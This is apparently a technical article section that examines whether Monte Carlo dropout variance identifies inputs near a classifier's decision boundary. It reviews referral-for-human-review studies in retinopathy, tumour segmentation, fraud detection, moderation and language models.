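When borderline inputs are rare, even a sensitive score can flag mostly inputs that are not borderline. In an invented set of 1,000 inputs, 50 are borderline, 50 are unfamiliar but not borderline, and 900 are ordinary. A threshold on dropout variance flags 80% of the borderline inputs, 80% of the unfamiliar ones and 5% of the ordinary ones. These groups contribute 40, 40 and 45 flagged inputs, so only 32% of the 125 flagged inputs are borderline.

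Using a stricter threshold and removing unfamiliar inputs would work much better together than either would alone. If a stricter threshold flagged no ordinary inputs and still caught 80% of the borderline and unfamiliar ones, only half of the flagged inputs would be borderline. Removing all the unfamiliar inputs first, with a score based on distance from the training data, would leave 40 borderline inputs among 85 flagged, or 47%. With both changes and 1% of ordinary inputs flagged, 40 of 49 flagged inputs, or 82%, would be borderline.

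The invented rates are also optimistic. If the scores in each group were normally distributed with the same spread, flagging 80% of borderline inputs and 5% of ordinary ones would require an AUC of about 0.96. Dropout's mutual information did not reach that for any kind of difficult image in Weiss and colleagues' tests. At the AUCs they measured on MNIST, 0.87 for ambiguous images and 0.83 for invalid ones, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs would flag about 24 of the 50 borderline inputs and 19 of the 50 unfamiliar ones. About 27% of the flagged inputs would be borderline.

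## Use in practice to select cases for human review

People can rarely check every prediction a classifier makes, so they have to choose which ones to check. With dropout, the usual procedure is to rank cases by variability, send the most variable to a person and accept the classifier's prediction for the rest. Researchers test this on labeled data by removing a growing share of the most variable cases and measuring accuracy on those that remain. As a control, they remove the same number of cases at random, which should leave accuracy roughly unchanged.

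Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, give a formula for the result when the reviewer is always right:

combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + share referred × error rate among referred cases.

A classifier that is 90% accurate might refer the 10% of cases with the most variable predictions for human review. If half of those cases are errors and the reviewers correct them all, the combined accuracy is 95%, compared with 91% for random referral. A result better than random therefore shows that errors are more common among the variable cases, but not that those cases lie near the decision boundary, because combined accuracy is calculated without using distance to the boundary and none of the applications below measured it.

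The goals of catching wrong predictions and measuring closeness to the boundary can conflict. *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) calls a correct prediction flagged for review "false uncertainty", since it wastes a reviewer's time. But if that case lies close to the boundary, a measure of closeness should flag it.

### Diabetic retinopathy

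Many later studies are modeled on *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017), which studied diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. Clinicians had graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced). The researchers trained one network to detect any disease (grade 1 or higher) and another to detect at least moderate disease (grade 2 or higher), both with a dropout rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer. They ran each photograph through a network 100 times with dropout on, then ranked the photographs by the standard deviation of the 100 predicted probabilities of disease.

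On 53,576 test photographs, the network for detecting any disease was about 87% accurate. Referring the fifth of photographs with the most variable predictions raised its accuracy on the rest to about 90%. These rounded figures imply that about 25% of the referred predictions were wrong, compared with 10% of the others. The referred photographs therefore included roughly two fifths of the errors, but the network had already labelled about 8,000 of those 10,700 photographs correctly.

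The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a diseased eye gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a healthy one. Messidor is a separate set of 1,200 photographs not used in training.

| Task and dataset | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disease, main dataset | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Moderate disease, main dataset | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
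| Any disease, Messidor | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Moderate disease, Messidor | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

Ranking by the entropy of a single run without dropout worked much less well. For detecting any disease, it was worse than random referral until about 30% of the photographs had gone to review. But the entropy of the averaged dropout prediction did about as well as the standard deviation. With two classes, that entropy gives the same ranking as the gap between the averaged probabilities. The gain may therefore come mostly from averaging predictions over masks rather than measuring their spread, as in the question-answering results of Kamath and colleagues.

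The clinicians' grades also allow a rough test of closeness, because some grades are next to the border between "healthy" and "diseased". Those grades dominated the most variable photographs in both tasks. The evidence is stronger for detecting moderate disease, where the grades next to the border are 1 and 2, so the result can't be explained by how common grade 0 is (about 73% of the data).

However, the pattern faded quickly. At a standard deviation threshold of about 0.1, which referred just under a quarter of the photographs, the mix of grades already resembled that of the whole dataset. Performance kept improving until at least 50% of the data had been referred, and Leibig and colleagues conclude that variability is informative well beyond the cases next to the border. This counts against the converse claim if "near" refers to human judgement. It is weaker evidence about the network's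 own boundary, which may pass close to a photograph that clinicians consider clearly healthy.

Some variable cases were also ambiguous because the patient had one healthy and one diseased eye. With a threshold of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from such patients, compared with about 8% of the others. Image quality may matter too. Earlier work had judged about 10% of the main dataset too poor to grade, but nobody knows how many of those photographs were among the variable ones.

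A threshold on the spread also gives no guarantee about errors among the cases that aren't sent for review. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* makes this point about dropout methods in general. It instead uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of grades designed to contain the true grade with a chosen frequency.

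### The edge of a brain tumour

When a segmentation network labels every pixel of a scan, "boundary" can mean a tumour's edge or a decision boundary. The edge is the line in the image between diseased and healthy tissue. The decision boundary for a pixel is the set of possible scans at which its label changes.

In tumour segmentation, the predicted edge is the outline of the area that the network labels as tumour. Neighbouring pixels on either side of this outline get different labels, so they fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The outline follows the tumour's real edge only where the segmentation is right. Pixels beside the outline can also have a large gap between their top two class probabilities, since the tumour probability may jump from 5% to 95% between neighbours.

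In *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, Saumya B (2025) measured dropout variance over whole scans and along the predicted edge. The data were 3,064 scans from 233 patients, a fifth of them kept for testing. The network had a dropout rate of 0.3 and ran 50 times per scan. Saumya B trained it four times, once on the original scans and three times with random changes to half of them. The table shows the correlations between a pixel's variance and whether its label was wrong.

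| Change to training scans | Variance, whole scan | Variance, predicted edge | Correlation with errors, whole scan | Correlation with errors, predicted edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0034 | 0.0590 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Flipping | 0.0044 | 0.0382 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Rotation | 0.0041 | 0.0457 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Scaling | 0.0027 | 0.0549 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

Variance was 9 to 20 times as high along the predicted edge as over the whole scan. This supports the claim that predictions vary where the predicted class changes, but it is an easy test to pass. Tumour pixels make up under 2% of the training scans, so the whole-scan average comes mostly from background pixels, whose tumour probability is probably close to zero and therefore cannot vary much.

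Along the edge itself, variance gave almost no indication of which pixels were wrong. Saumya B concludes that variance is a poor guide to errors, which is right for a clinician who wants to correct the outline. But the result is little evidence for or against variance as a measure of closeness to the decision boundary. If the edge pixels all have probabilities around 50%, each is wrong about half the time, and even a perfect measure of distance could not pick out the errors. Saumya B suggests trying predictive entropy or mutual information. Mutual information is unlikely to help much, since it ranks pixels with equal average probabilities in nearly the same order as variance does.

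### Transactions, landmines and exploding stars

Errors can also lie far from the decision boundary, where a measure of closeness would not flag them. Alarab and colleagues trained a network to separate licit from illicit Bitcoin transactions, using 34 time periods for training and the next 15 for testing. They rejected transactions with mutual information above 0.5 over 100 runs. This raised accuracy on the remaining transactions only from 96.6% to 96.7%, and the F1 score, which combines the share of illicit transactions found with the share of alarms that are right, from 0.729 to 0.736. Most of the wrong predictions hardly varied between runs.

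Alarab and colleagues suggest that the misclassified transactions may lie far from the boundary, or that the available features may place them among the wrong class. Under either explanation, a score that measured closeness correctly would be low for them. The result therefore weakens the case for using the score for referral but does not contradict either claim about the boundary. Training with dropout and averaging the runs seemed to help far more than rejection, since a network trained without dropout had an F1 score of only 0.619.

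In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) used a network to sort simulated pictures into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. It labelled all 248 ordinary test images correctly, yet some of its predictions varied noticeably over 100 runs. Referring any of these images would have taken a reviewer's time without catching an error. Khan, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), in *ProteoKnight*, still find such cases useful, and recommend further checks on types of protein sequence that their classifier labels accurately but with low confidence.

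The landmine study also applied attacks of increasing strength to one picture of a grenade. The reported variance rose from 0.222 to 0.555 under the fast gradient sign method and to 5.614 under projected gradient descent. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so these are probably variances of the logits. That would explain why the variance kept rising, whereas Feinman and colleagues found that the variance of the probabilities fell once an attack had gone well past the boundary. Since a logit's variance can be large at any distance from the boundary, anyone using this procedure to find borderline cases should apply the softmax before computing the variance.

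Astronomers look for exploding stars by subtracting an old image of the sky from a new one, but most of the differences are artefacts. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate real detections from artefacts. When they projected the activity of its last hidden layer onto a plane, the most uncertain detections gathered where the two classes meet.

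This is what the original idea predicts, but the evidence is visual, and the projection does not reliably preserve distances. In addition, the uncertainty was estimated from dropout runs of two networks trained together, so it partly reflects disagreement between them. Measuring the distance to the boundary directly would have been easy, because the earlier formula |m|/‖w‖ gives it in that layer's feature space.

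The study also tested dropout on a single network. Over 4,820 detections, the spread of its outputs across runs had a rank correlation of −0.24 with the signal-to-noise ratio, compared with −0.29 for the spread across 50 separately trained networks. Outputs thus tended to vary more for fainter detections, but the relationship was weak, and it almost disappeared among misclassified detections.

### Comments for moderators

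In text moderation, a classifier scores comments for toxicity and people review a selection. Kivlichan and colleagues compared sending moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores, which is common practice, with sending them those with the most uncertain scores. They trained classifiers on 200,000 Wikipedia discussion comments and applied them to a million comments from news sites, about 2.5% of which were toxic. One version used BERT, a language model, with ten dropout runs per comment.

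Selecting by uncertainty consistently worked better. But the score was m(1 − m), where m is the average probability of toxicity, so it ranks comments by their top-two gap. It does contain the dropout variance v, because

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) over runs + v.

The two parts are 0.0475 and 0.2025 for input Y in the earlier example, and 0.25 and 0 for input X. Both inputs score 0.25, so a moderator would be as likely to receive a comment on which every run is undecided as one on which confident runs conflict. The study supports sending borderline comments to people, but it does not test whether variability can be used to identify those comments.

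Gharoun and colleagues show the same confusion when they describe high predictive entropy as a sign that predictions fluctuate between runs. Input X is a counterexample. Kivlichan and colleagues also assume that moderators always give the right answer. This assumption is least realistic for comments on which informed people would disagree, and those comments are likely to be among the ones selected for review.

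### Language models

Monte Carlo dropout is poorly suited to most current large language models because developers have largely stopped using dropout in pretraining. These models see most of their training text only once, so there is little overfitting for dropout to prevent. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the models performed better without dropout. If a model never trained with dropout, the Bayesian argument does not apply, and each mask removes units that the network never learned to work without.

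Even models from families that use dropout can lose accuracy when it is on at inference. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 small language models, with 4 million to 355 million parameters, to judge whether an answer or continuation was correct. They ran each model 100 times on 200 test items at a dropout rate of 0.1. Dropout lowered accuracy in 10 of the 19 models, in the worst case from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is about chance.

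When single runs do no better than guessing, their disagreement is weak evidence of where the intact model's boundary lies. The model mutation study described earlier guarded against this by keeping only altered networks with at least 90% of the original accuracy. At least three of the 19 models would fail that test. Others lost little accuracy, and the best of them was still 79.6% accurate with dropout on, so each model needs its own check. Caiado and Hahsler measured stability by the change in overall accuracy between runs. Overall accuracy can stay constant while individual answers flip in both directions, so their results do not show which inputs varied.

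Dropout may also disturb a large model in ways unrelated to the prompt. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) applied both at inference and tested how accurately the models could tell them apart. If a model's answer can depend on the disturbance itself, a changed answer does not necessarily mean that the prompt was close to a boundary.

The method would suit a safety classifier, which labels prompts as acceptable or harmful, better than a model that writes free text, because the classifier has a definite decision boundary. None of the studies described here uses dropout to find borderline prompts for a safety classifier, though the moderation study comes closest. A developer could keep a language model frozen and train a few added layers with dropout to classify its internal features. Gharoun and colleagues built their image classifiers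 this way. The spread in predictions would then reflect only how the added layers weigh those features, and the developer would still have to check it against measured distances to the boundary.

### The cost of repeated runs

Running a network T times takes T times the computation of one run. *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* names this as the main drawback for medical use, although averaging the runs also improved the diagnostic performance of its three networks by 1.4% to 2.2%. In Leibig and colleagues' study, 100 consecutive runs took less than 200 milliseconds per photograph on graphics cards of the time. The whole test set took about three hours, far less than specialists would need to examine the 10,700 photographs referred. The extra computation matters more for large models and for systems that must classify millions of items or respond immediately.

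The most effective way to reduce computation is to repeat only the part of the network that changes between runs. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result each time, so one can compute it once and store it. In the landmine classifier, the only dropout layer comes just before the final layer, which needs about 8,000 multiplications. The whole network needs roughly four billion, so 100 repetitions of the final layer add about 0.02% to the computation. In such a network, the earlier formula for s² gives the exact variance of the logits from a single run, so estimating it doesn't require sampling. Leibig and colleagues could not have saved much computation this way, because their dropout began after the first convolutional layer.

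The number of runs can also vary by case. After 20 runs, a case far from the threshold needs no more, and the remaining runs can go to cases near it. This would miss inputs whose prediction changes sharply under only a few masks. Screening first with a single ordinary run would take even less computation, but it would discard every confident prediction that dropout might have shown to be unstable, as dropout did for many ordinary digits in LeNet-5.
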